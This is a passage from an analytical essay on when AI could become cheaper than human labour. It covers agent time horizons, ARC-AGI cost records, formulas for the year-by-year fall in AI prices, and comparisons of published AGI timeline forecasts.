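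Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison at a success rate of 80%. He puts the horizon for real work at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google, while estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer. He derived those longer estimates from the models' scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index, not from METR's measurements of the models, and he acknowledges objections to using the index this way. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible, which would make the agents look worse than they are. Even so, OpenAI itself reports that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones.

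If the agent's horizon is shorter, it becomes more expensive than a person on shorter tasks. With a three-hour horizon for real research, the agent costs as much as a person on tasks of about 15 hours if checking is free, and on tasks of under six hours if checking costs a quarter as much as the work. At OpenAI's 75% failure rate, an agent needs an average of four tries per success, assuming the attempts are independent. If each try uses tokens worth 3% of the human cost, four tries cost 12%. Checking each try for another 25% raises the total to 112%.

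OpenAI's heaviest users spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents, according to Udinmwen. That would pay for about 24 engineers working eight-hour days at $120 an hour. Outsiders can't calculate the cost ratio from this figure because they don't know how much work the agents did for the money. But the spending shows that a company will pay this much when it values the speed or the scale.

METR expects agents' time horizons outside software to range over several orders of magnitude. It has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks and score substantially lower when people judge the whole piece of work than when automatic tests do. A program can pass every test and still need hours of tidying before a colleague would accept it.

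The November update included a few tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models had to design AI evaluations for METR's researchers to use. The staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, while every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. METR has too few tasks of this kind to say yet how quickly models are improving at them.

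Someone also had to read the designs to discover that they were bad. At METR's rate of $143.61 an hour, four hours of an expert's reading costs about $570, which is more than the roughly $170 that a week-long task would cost with an agent working at 3% of the human cost.

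## How fast the price of a given ability falls

Cheaper tokens can turn an overpriced system into a cheap one when computation makes up most of the bill, though they don't reduce the cost of having an expert check the system's work. The ARC-AGI tests are the best public record of how quickly such systems get cheaper, because ARC Prize publishes costs as well as scores. ARC Prize designed the tests around its own definition of AGI, but the tasks are also fixed, so one can track the price of completing them from year to year.

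In the first two versions of the test, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

### From $4,560 to $11.64

*OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, December 2024) reported results for a preview of OpenAI's o3 at two settings. With six attempts per puzzle, o3 scored 75.7% at about $27 a puzzle. With 1,024 attempts, and about 172 times as much computation, it scored 87.5% at about $4,560 a puzzle. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle, so o3 cost a little over 5 times as much as a person at the lower setting and about 900 times as much at the higher one.

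The higher setting solved about 12 more puzzles out of 100 and added $453,000 to the bill, or about $38,000 for each extra puzzle.

These costs are estimates, because OpenAI had not set a price for o3. ARC Prize multiplied the number of tokens by the price of a related model, and it has twice changed which model it uses. From March 2025 it used the o1-pro price, and since December 2025 it has used the o3-pro price of $80 per million tokens. The figure of about $200 a puzzle for the lower setting, given in the LessWrong argument that AGI might stay too expensive, is presumably based on the o1-pro price. At that price, the higher setting would have cost about $34,000 a puzzle. The estimate for the same test run has therefore changed more than sevenfold.

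OpenAI demonstrated but never sold the system that ARC Prize tested, as one might expect when an ability first appears at 900 times the human cost. The o3 it released in April 2025 was a different version that cost less and scored lower.

A year after the preview, ARC Prize tested GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 90.5% at $11.64 a puzzle. The higher setting of o3 had cost about 390 times as much and scored slightly lower. The lower setting had cost only a little more than twice as much as GPT-5.2 Pro, but scored 15 points lower.

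The price fell 390-fold in large part because o3 had gained its last 12 points by making 1,024 attempts at every puzzle, which was very expensive. Most of that expense disappears once a better model needs only a few attempts. An AGI that at first relied on many repeated attempts might become cheaper just as abruptly. Even at the lower price, GPT-5.2 Pro cost more than twice as much as a person.

### The harder puzzles

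ARC-AGI-2 has the same format but harder puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two to ten members of the public tried each puzzle and at least two of them solved it. The average test-taker solves 60%, according to The Decoder's *the arc benchmarks fall marks another casualty of relentless ai optimization*.

| Date | System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Winner of the annual contest | 24% | $0.20 |
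| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | 54% | $31 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| First half of 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 85% | $1.87 |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.1% | $2.74 |

Poetiq, a company that builds software around other firms' models, had Gemini 3 Pro check and revise its answers repeatedly. This raised the score by 23 points and made each puzzle cost 38 times as much. GPT-5.5 then scored 31 points higher for a sixteenth of the price. Most of the 2025 figures come from ARC Prize (2025), and the one for Opus 4.8 comes from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

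Suppose a person's attempt at one of these puzzles also costs $5. At a 60% success rate, each puzzle a person solves costs $8.33. Each solved puzzle cost $29 with GPT-5.2 Pro, 3.5 times the human cost, and $2.20 with GPT-5.5, 0.26 times the human cost. On that assumption, AI went from clearly more expensive than people to clearly cheaper in about half a year.

The contest entries improved even more. They have to run offline on limited hardware, with a budget of $50 of computation for 120 puzzles, or 42 cents each, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. In December 2025 ARC Prize thought that closing the efficiency gap would take new science and ideas as well as engineering. A year later four teams passed 85%, and the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). Claude Opus 5 had scored about the same in July, 90.4%, on a different set of hidden puzzles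 (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

### The games

Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* that every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, when it came out in March 2026. At first, then, there were almost no successes to price. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 set a record of 1.5% in a run that cost about $10,000. Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. GPT-6 Astra's record runs in September cost $26,098 in the standard setup and $18,817 in the one that preserved its reasoning.

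Those are totals for the whole set of hidden games, so they aren't comparable with the costs per puzzle. ARC Prize paid its human players $115 for a 90-minute session, in which they tried about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed. A completed game therefore cost about $18, and Astra's $18,817 would have paid for more than 1,000 of them. ARC Prize had planned to build only hundreds of games in total, so Astra almost certainly cost more than human players would have. If the hidden set contained 100 games, Astra cost about 11 times as much.

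In the standard setup, Astra cost less to run with more reasoning. It cost $49,791 and scored 35.2% with reasoning turned off, but cost about half as much and scored 62.7% at the maximum setting. The likely reason for the lower cost is that every move uses tokens, and a player that plans badly makes many unnecessary moves.

In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with its reasoning preserved and 70.3% in the standard setup, where Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%. Faisal gives no costs for these runs, but token prices allow a rough estimate for Astra. Its tokens cost a fifth less than GPT-6 Astra's, so a run using as many tokens as GPT-6 Astra's $18,817 run would cost about $15,000. It may well have used fewer, since OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results from fewer output tokens. Fable 5.2 has the same token prices, but its cost can't be estimated without a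 token count.

The contest produced a far cheaper system for these games too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard using one graphics card for nine hours. If the card rents for $2 an hour, the run cost $18. Three months earlier, GPT-6 Astra's standard run had cost over a thousand times as much and scored 13 points lower. This comparison favors the contest entry, because the entry played different games and kept its notes in files that the standard setup doesn't provide. Astra's run with preserved reasoning, which solved nearly everything, is a fairer comparison. Still, much of the cost of Astra's runs was clearly avoidable.

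### What lowers the price

Epoch AI attributes the fall in prices to several improvements that happen together.

One reason the price falls is that smaller models catch up with larger ones. In distillation, a developer has a strong model write many worked solutions, then trains a smaller model to imitate them. The smaller model does less arithmetic for each token, so its tokens are cheaper. Better training methods also help smaller models catch up, even without a stronger model to copy.

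Models also learn to reach an answer in fewer tokens. For example, Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. Models could often use far fewer tokens, because they often reason for longer than a problem needs. Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC puzzle with 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000 to solve the same puzzle.

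Running a finished model for users has also become more efficient. Frieder's entry in the ARC-AGI-2 contest used several of the standard techniques. Its model has 176 billion parameters, which would take up 352 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each, but the four graphics chips available for the contest have 96 gigabytes between them. Frieder removed some parts of the model, stored most of the rest at three bits per parameter, and trained the compressed model to imitate the original. At three bits per parameter, the complete model would need about 66 gigabytes.

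Frieder also used speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. When the draft is right, this yields several tokens in about the time the large model usually takes to produce one. Otherwise, the large model keeps the tokens before the first mistake and replaces the wrong one.

Changes to the software around a model can save as much as changes to the model itself. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 played the benchmark's games better and more efficiently when it kept its earlier reasoning and summarized long histories. ARC Prize found that a similar setup cut GPT-6 Astra's token use by 49% on the games Astra solved both with and without it.

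Finally, each generation of chips does more arithmetic per dollar. These improvements multiply. If each token takes half as much computation, a task needs half as many tokens, and chips do 40% more work per dollar, the price of the task falls by a factor of 2 × 2 × 1.4 = 5.6.

Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Its main example is FrontierMath, a research-level mathematics test. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of the problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to do the same, but its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold. A threefold drop over eight months is equivalent to a 5.2-fold drop per year, which is at the low end of Epoch's range.

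### How long a system stays overpriced

Let *R* be a system's cost ratio when it first appears, and *f* the factor by which its price falls each year. If wages stay the same, the cost ratio after *t* years is

cost ratio = *R* / *f*<sup>*t*</sup>

The system reaches cost parity when this equals 1, which means *f*<sup>*t*</sup> = *R*. Taking logarithms gives

*t* = ln(*R*) / ln(*f*)

A system that starts at 100 times the human cost takes 2 years to reach parity if its price falls tenfold a year, and 2.9 years if it falls fivefold.

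| Starting cost ratio | Price halves yearly | Falls 5× yearly | Falls 10× yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 years | 0.4 years | 0.3 years |
| 5 | 2.3 years | 1.0 years | 0.7 years |
| 10 | 3.3 years | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| 100 | 6.6 years | 2.9 years | 2.0 years |
| 1,000 | 10.0 years | 4.3 years | 3.0 years |

The system will cost half as much as a person once its price has fallen by a factor of 2*R*, rather than *R*. If *R* is 100, that takes 2.3 years when the price falls tenfold a year and 3.3 years when it falls fivefold a year.

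An error in the starting ratio has a fairly small effect on the date of parity. ARC Prize's two prices for o3 differ more than sevenfold, but at *f* = 10 that changes the date by less than 11 months. The rate of decline matters more, especially if it slows. If the price fell tenfold in the first year and then halved each year, a system with a starting ratio of 100 would take 4.3 years to reach parity instead of 2.

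The formula also assumes that the whole cost falls. If people have to check the work, and checking costs a fixed share *v* of the human cost, then only *R* − *v* falls and

*t* = ln((*R* − *v*) / (1 − *v*)) / ln(*f*)

With *R* = 100 and *f* = 10, parity takes 2.3 years instead of 2 if *v* = 0.5, and 3 years if *v* = 0.9. If checking costs as much as doing the work, the system never reaches parity, however cheap computation becomes.

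For o3's higher setting, where *R* was about 900, Epoch AI's range implies parity in 3 to 4.2 years. The price fell much faster, bringing the ratio down to 2.3 after one year. GPT-5.5's $1.87 on the harder puzzles suggests that parity on the original ones came within about 18 months. Epoch AI's range therefore underestimated how fast the price would fall for ARC puzzles, though it could still overestimate the rate for an ordinary job.

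### Cheap at puzzles, or cheap in general?

The price of passing a test can fall because developers train their models for that test. OpenAI trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public practice puzzles, and later models seem to have learned from the puzzles too. ARC Prize gives models the grids as plain numbers, without saying which number stands for which colour. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning still included the correct pairings "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". ARC Prize thinks this familiarity is helping models solve its puzzles, but it doesn't know by how much or whether developers intended it.

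The cheapest systems are very narrow. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small model trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. If the 67 cents covers all 400 puzzles in the public test set, each cost less than a fifth of a cent. But the model can only solve ARC puzzles, and it solved just 7% of the harder ones. When Poetiq announced a later result of 75% on ARC-AGI-2, one observer objected that its method was specific to the test and might not transfer to real work.

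The purpose-built systems are therefore weak evidence about the future price of AGI, since an employer can't use a puzzle solver for bookkeeping. The price drop from GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.5 is better evidence, because both are general models that people use for other work. But prices probably fall more slowly in general, because few jobs have clear answers, a public set of practice problems and nearly $1 million in annual prizes.

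### Brittle small models

Epoch AI warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so part of the measured fall in prices may not be real. It also expects that below some size a model can't be a capable general agent, however it is trained. If so, the price of a simple skill could keep falling after the price of AGI had stopped falling.

A brittle model can cost more per finished job even when its tokens are much cheaper. Suppose a large model costs $10 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time, while a small one costs $1 and succeeds 40% of the time. Somebody has to spend $20 checking each attempt:

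large model: ($10 + $20) / 0.8 = $37.50 per success

small model: ($1 + $20) / 0.4 = $52.50 per success

A chart of prices per attempt would show a tenfold fall, while the buyer's real cost had risen by 40%.

### Scarce chips

Sellers charge what customers will pay, which may be well above the cost of the computation. If an early AGI could do valuable work and there weren't enough chips to meet demand, sellers would have little reason to lower prices as their costs fell.

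A chip shortage matters more if it keeps getting worse. Suppose better models and software cut the computation needed for a task fivefold each year. If a shortage then doubled the rent of chips once, parity would come about five months later. If rents doubled every year, the price would fall only 2.5-fold a year, and a system that started at a ratio of 100 would take 5 years to reach parity instead of 2.9. Rents could hardly double every year for long, because each improvement in efficiency lets the same chips do more work, and high rents give manufacturers a reason to build more. A shortage is more likely to delay parity than to prevent it.

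### New models at the old price

The price of a fixed ability can fall quickly while the price of the best available model stays the same or rises. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 at its maximum setting cost an average of $3.76 per task in the firm's test collection, 20% more than Fable 5. Fable 5.1 produced about 1.7 times as many output tokens. It would have cost about $5.16 per task, or 64% more than Fable 5, if Anthropic had not cut its price for cached text.

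Buyers who can accept slightly less than the best often save a lot. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Fable 5 scored 60 on the same firm's index at $2.75 a task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 at $1.54. The price gap has since become much wider. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra at $4 a task, whereas Artificial Analysis's average for Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting is $26.54. Fable 5.2 leads the index only at that setting, and Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it ties with its rivals one setting lower.

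Mowshowitz also describes OpenAI's charts. On most of them, GPT-6.2 reaches any given score for much less money than Anthropic's models do. He warns that OpenAI chose charts that make its products look good.

The formula tracks the price of one level of ability over time, so it is consistent with high prices for the newest models. A firm that needs its invoices processed can wait for the price to fall and then stay with the cheap model. Last year's ability may be worth little to a trading firm or an AI company once its competitors have something better. Such a firm might keep buying the most expensive system every year, long after the first AGI had become cheaper than an employee.

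## Estimates of when it could happen

Most published forecasts for AGI estimate when a system will have the required capability, at any price. A few also include a price, and a few require the system to be in wide use.

### Ten steps to 0.4%

In 2023 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043. This is the most demanding threshold, requiring deployment at scale at a cost of no more than $25 an hour. They multiplied the probabilities of ten steps, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps had succeeded.

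| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Somebody invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns jobs faster than people do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Robots become cheap and capable | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't stop it | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay, for instance by warning people to slow down | 90% |
| Wars don't stop it | 70% |
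| Pandemics don't stop it | 90% |
| Economic depressions don't stop it | 95% |

Multiplied together, their estimates for the first two steps give a 24% chance that by 2043 somebody would know how to build AI that could quickly learn most jobs. Adding the price condition cuts that to just under 4%.

A forecast built this way tends to come out low, because ten steps with an 80% chance each have only about an 11% chance of all succeeding. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge the problem, but they think all ten steps are necessary and believe they allowed for how success at one step affects the next. For example, they expected a world close to AGI to build chip factories and power plants much faster than today, but also to face more regulation and a higher risk of war.

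### Where the 16% comes from

Nobody knew how much computation an AGI would need, so the estimates started from the brain. In an earlier estimate, Ajeya Cotra assumed 10<sup>15</sup> connections between nerve cells, each carrying about one signal a second and doing one operation per signal. That gives 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, which Cotra raised to 10<sup>16</sup> for some calculations.

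Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought this far too low. One study had needed about 1,000 artificial neurons to reproduce the behavior of a single real one, which adds a factor of 1,000. They also argued that a nerve cell does computation even when it stays silent. Since it could fire about 100 times a second, they added another factor of 100:

10<sup>15</sup> × 1,000 × 100 = 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second

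Starting from 10<sup>16</sup> gives 10<sup>21</sup>. The best AI chip of 2023, Nvidia's H100, did about 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second, and they assumed it would rent for $2.50 an hour at scale. A dollar an hour therefore bought 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, and an artificial brain would have cost

10<sup>20</sup> / (4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) = $250,000 an hour

or $2.5 million an hour at the higher estimate. Getting from there to $25 takes an improvement of four to five orders of magnitude. They asked for at least five, partly because the $25 also has to cover training and robot bodies.

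Better chips could supply only part of that. The performance per dollar of Nvidia's chips was improving by about 27% a year. They projected this to a 38-fold gain over 15 years and allowed five more years to manufacture the resulting chips. They gave a 98% chance of at least a tenfold improvement, 48% for a hundredfold, 8% for a thousandfold and 2% for ten thousandfold.

The rest would have to come from an AGI that needs less computation than a brain. Here they admitted they had little idea, so they spread the probability evenly over ten levels, from 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second or less to 10<sup>25</sup> or more. Combining the two sets of probabilities gives the 16%:

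| Computation the AGI needs (operations a second) | Chance | Chip improvement needed | Chance of that | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>16</sup> or less | 10% | 10× | 98% | 9.8% |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 10% | 100× | 48% | 4.8% |
| 10<sup>18</sup> | 10% | 1,000× | 8% | 0.8% |
| 10<sup>19</sup> | 10% | 10,000× | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10<sup>20</sup> or more | 60% | Over 10,000× | Ignored | 0% |
| Total | | | | 15.6% |

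The result is sensitive to rounding. Some combinations come to exactly $25 an hour, such as an AGI that needs 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second on chips ten times better than the H100. The total excludes these combinations, which together have a probability of about 10%. Including them would raise the total to about 26%.

The estimate for the brain matters more. Using Cotra's estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> and keeping everything else the same raises the chance of getting below $25 from 16% to about 66%. The final probability is still only 1.6%, because it also depends on the other nine steps.

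### What later evidence has changed

The forecast of chip progress has held up. An October 2026 revision of Benjamin Todd's *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, written for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, assumes that chips improve by 30% a year.

The brain-based estimate looks like a much weaker guide to what useful AI costs. The imaginary 1,000-agent system performs about 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. If it does the work of only 20 engineers, that is 2.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> for each engineer, or 1/4,000 of the lower estimate for the brain. At the 2023 price of computation, each engineer's share would cost about $63 an hour. Real agents have also completed software tasks for a few percent of a programmer's wage. This evidence makes the expensive end of the range, where an AGI needs as much computation as thousands of brains, hard to believe, though it doesn't show that AI could do every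 job so cheaply.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were nearly certain that if AGI became cheap by 2043, it would be because it needed far less computation than a brain does.

Their 40% estimate for fast learning also looks too low, at least for work on a computer. They worried that many skills take years of sequential practice. In their example, an AI chef can't bake a hundred soufflés one after another any faster than a person can. But developers now train agents in many virtual environments at once, which is one of the solutions the paper suggested. The worry still applies to physical work like baking, and to office jobs where it takes months to find out whether a decision was right.

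### The cost of scaling, as it looked in 2022

A year earlier, the computer scientist Boaz Barak had estimated costs, but not a date, in *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate*. He distinguished wide deployment from a proof of concept, meaning a system that could work as an above-average employee in many remote jobs. He optimistically assumed that a larger version of the models of 2022 would be enough, and guessed that it would need 10 to 100 trillion parameters.

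A larger model needs more text to learn from and more computation for each piece of text, so training cost rises with the square of the model's size. Starting from $5 million for GPT-3, Barak estimated $50 billion for a model with 10 trillion parameters and $5 trillion for one with 100 trillion. He doubted that anyone would build a system that cost over $100 billion to train.

For a model with *X* trillion parameters, he estimated that producing words at the speed of human speech would cost about $*X* an hour. But people think more than they say, and the system might need many attempts to be reliable, so he multiplied this by 10 to 100:

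cost of replacing one person = $10*X* to $100*X* an hour

At 10 trillion parameters the cost is $100 to $1,000 an hour, and at 100 trillion it is $1,000 to $10,000. He thought a system that cost $1,000 an hour was unlikely to replace people on a large scale.

Barak was right that models would use many hidden words for each one they show, but his price per word was too high. The formula implies $1,000 per million tokens for a model with 10 trillion parameters, compared with $40 for the output of the leading models in November 2026. The companies that make these models don't publish their sizes, so outsiders can't tell how much of the difference comes from smaller models and how much from cheaper operation.

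### Surveys and their record

The combined forecast in the AI Impacts survey published in 2024 gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The 50% date for every occupation was 2116, so the odd gap between the two questions in the earlier survey remained.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also point out that researchers in that earlier survey gave a later date for automating AI research than for automating all human tasks, which include AI research. They suspect that people notice the difficult details of their own jobs but overlook those of other people's jobs.

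AI Impacts ran a newer survey of over 1,000 researchers in December 2024. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026.

Todd found that most of the forecasts he checked, including his own, underestimated how fast AI would progress. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it had solved 94% by September. Most forecasters expected the 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but he thinks anyone who expected their six-month predictions to take six to 18 months would have done well.

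Forecasts of AI's economic effects have been more accurate than forecasts of its capabilities. Most people predicted that AI would not have a large effect on employment or GDP by now, and it hasn't. So there is a good case for moving capability forecasts earlier, but less reason to move forecasts of wide use.

### Forecasts in late 2026

The AI Futures Project gives the earliest dates of any detailed forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect the project's "Superhuman AI Researcher", a system as good as the best human researchers, to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. Both forecasts count a system regardless of its price.

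Three months earlier, the group had reported only slightly shorter dates in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group changed its mind mainly because of a report by METR on progress inside Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as it had historically, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which fits 2<sup>0.8</sup> ≈ 1.74. Applying the same conversion to METR's range gives roughly 1.2 to 2.4.

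They then used several methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speedup gained from each extra point on an index of AI ability | July or December 2027 |
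| Tom Davidson's simple model, assuming better software alone can keep progress accelerating | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, using only the runs that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of them rely on METR's estimate or on what AI companies report about themselves. The last method could also select runs that match the new figure for the wrong reasons, because so few runs match it. In August, even the most aggressive version of the full model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speedup by November. Requiring the runs to also match a 1.2-fold speedup in May gives a later date. The bottom of the range for November is also 1.2-fold, which would mean no acceleration since May.

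The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved a lot in a year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their "AI 2027" scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In April, the group reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the speedup from AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

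Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the update is in the right direction but that some people are overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50%, and would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028. Croxton (2026) reports in *'I was seriously wrong'* that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

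80,000 Hours, which is more cautious, defines AGI as a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks better than people, and puts the chance of one by 2035 above 50%. It gives a 40% chance that AI will have transformative effects within the next few years, a 30% chance that this will take until the first half of the 2030s, and a 30% chance of other outcomes, including AI remaining a tool for decades. Todd adds that these numbers can easily change by 25 percentage points from one day to the next.

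80,000 Hours thinks AI systems that earned $10 trillion a year would probably be close to AGI, though it calls that an order-of-magnitude guess. The leading AI companies earn about $100 billion a year, and their revenue has more than tripled annually for over four years. Four more years of tripling would bring it to about $8 trillion. Revenue is a good indicator of useful work because customers have to pay for the work, but it depends on how widely people use a system as well as on the system's ability.

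Forecasting sites need an explicit rule for deciding when AGI has arrived. Barak described the rule on Metaculus, a forecasting site, as more or less perfect exam and IQ scores plus passing a Turing test, and dismissed such a system as a "parlor trick". Metaculus also has a stricter question, which requires the system to assemble a complicated model car from written instructions. Neither rule takes price into account. Because robots lag behind software, the car requirement alone could make a forecast under the stricter rule years later.

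The table sorts the main forecasts by threshold.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Threshold | Date or chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Capable at any price | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | AI can take over AI research | Capable at any price | Just under 50% in 2027 |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | Capable at any price | About 2028 |
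| 80,000 Hours | AI does almost all cognitive tasks better than people | Capable at any price | Over 50% by 2035 |
| AI Impacts survey | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | Clearly cheaper, for most tasks | 50% by 2047 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | AI does nearly all work for under $25 an hour, in wide use | Deployed at scale | 0.4% by 2043 |

### Reasons to expect it later

The best reason to doubt that AGI will arrive by 2030 or 2032 is the gap between work that a program can check and work that it can't. 80,000 Hours sets out this argument, though it finds it only partly convincing. AI may become superhuman at mathematics and most coding but stay poor at the long, vague projects that make up much of most professional jobs. If coding is half of an engineer's work and AI makes it ten times as fast, the engineer gets only about 1.8 times as much done:

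1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10) ≈ 1.8

On this view, AI companies would eventually run out of easily checked work to automate. Their revenue would then stop growing, which would slow investment and, in turn, progress.

The effect on dates depends on where AI starts on ordinary work and how quickly it improves. METR's tests put the 80% time horizon at about three hours in September 2026, while Naam's estimate for real tasks inside OpenAI is 16 minutes. Suppose AGI needs a horizon of one month of work, or about 167 hours. If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate from September 2026, it reaches a month on these dates:

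| Starting point | Doubles every 4 months | Doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours (METR's tests) | August 2028 | Early 2030 |
| 16 minutes (real tasks at OpenAI) | October 2029 | Early 2032 |

The length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months on METR's recent trend and every seven months on its older one. Someone who trusts the lower starting point and the slower trend can reasonably expect no AGI before 2032, even if progress continues. Being able to do month-long tasks may also be too low a bar for AGI, since many jobs depend on what a person learned years ago.

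Other sceptics think a key ability is missing. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that AI couldn't do most jobs until it could learn continually from its work, as an employee does, and that this might need a breakthrough. But Mowshowitz reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI programmer, said in October 2025 that useful agents were ten years away. Two months later he tried newer ones and wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. These reversals are evidence against confident claims that a particular obstacle will last for decades, but current systems are still weak at learning on the job.

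AI may also need experience that it can get only by doing real work in the world, which takes time however fast the computers are. War, an economic crisis or strict regulation could also delay AGI. 80,000 Hours thinks people could eventually overcome most of these obstacles, but that the delays could push AGI into the late 2030s.

### From capability to cost parity

Estimating when AGI would match the cost of human labor requires a date for its first appearance, a starting cost ratio and a rate of price decline. Suppose an AGI-like system appears at the start of 2028 and costs 100 times as much as the people it could replace. It would reach cost parity in two years, at the start of 2030, if its price fell tenfold a year, or in 2.9 years, in late 2030, if its price fell fivefold a year. A system that appeared at the end of 2028 would reach parity between the end of 2030 and late 2031.

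At a starting ratio of 1,000, a system that appears at the start of 2028 would reach cost parity with people in 2031 or the spring of 2032. If the system costs less than people from the beginning, as agents already do on many software tasks, it reaches parity as soon as it appears.

The AI Futures Project's forecast can be converted in the same way. With a starting ratio of 100, its 35–65% chance of capability before 2028 becomes the same chance of parity before 2030 or late 2030, depending on how fast the cost falls. Very capable AI might also speed up the work that makes AI cheaper. If a fivefold yearly decline in cost happened 1.7 times as fast, parity would take 1.7 years instead of 2.9.

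80,000 Hours suggests a much larger premium for getting an ability early. In its example, a buyer pays $100,000 in 2026 for an answer that would cost $1 in 2028. That implies the price falls about 316-fold a year, far faster than Epoch AI's estimate of five- to tenfold. The price of o3 on ARC puzzles fell at a similar rate, 390-fold in one year, so the example could be right for a system that relies on enormous numbers of attempts. But the example is based on a 2023 estimate of how far extra thinking can replace training.

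### Chips, power and capital

Once AI can do a job for the same cost as a human worker, replacing workers becomes worthwhile, but there may not be enough chips to do so. The computing power available for AI has been growing about threefold a year, partly because AI has taken a larger share of the world's most advanced chip production. According to 80,000 Hours, that share is now around half. If it doubles again, further growth will depend on new factories, which need machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make.

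In a pessimistic case, ASML could supply only enough machines for chip production to grow 20% a year from 2029. If chips also improved by 30% a year, available computation would grow by a factor of 1.56 a year (1.2 × 1.3) instead of three.

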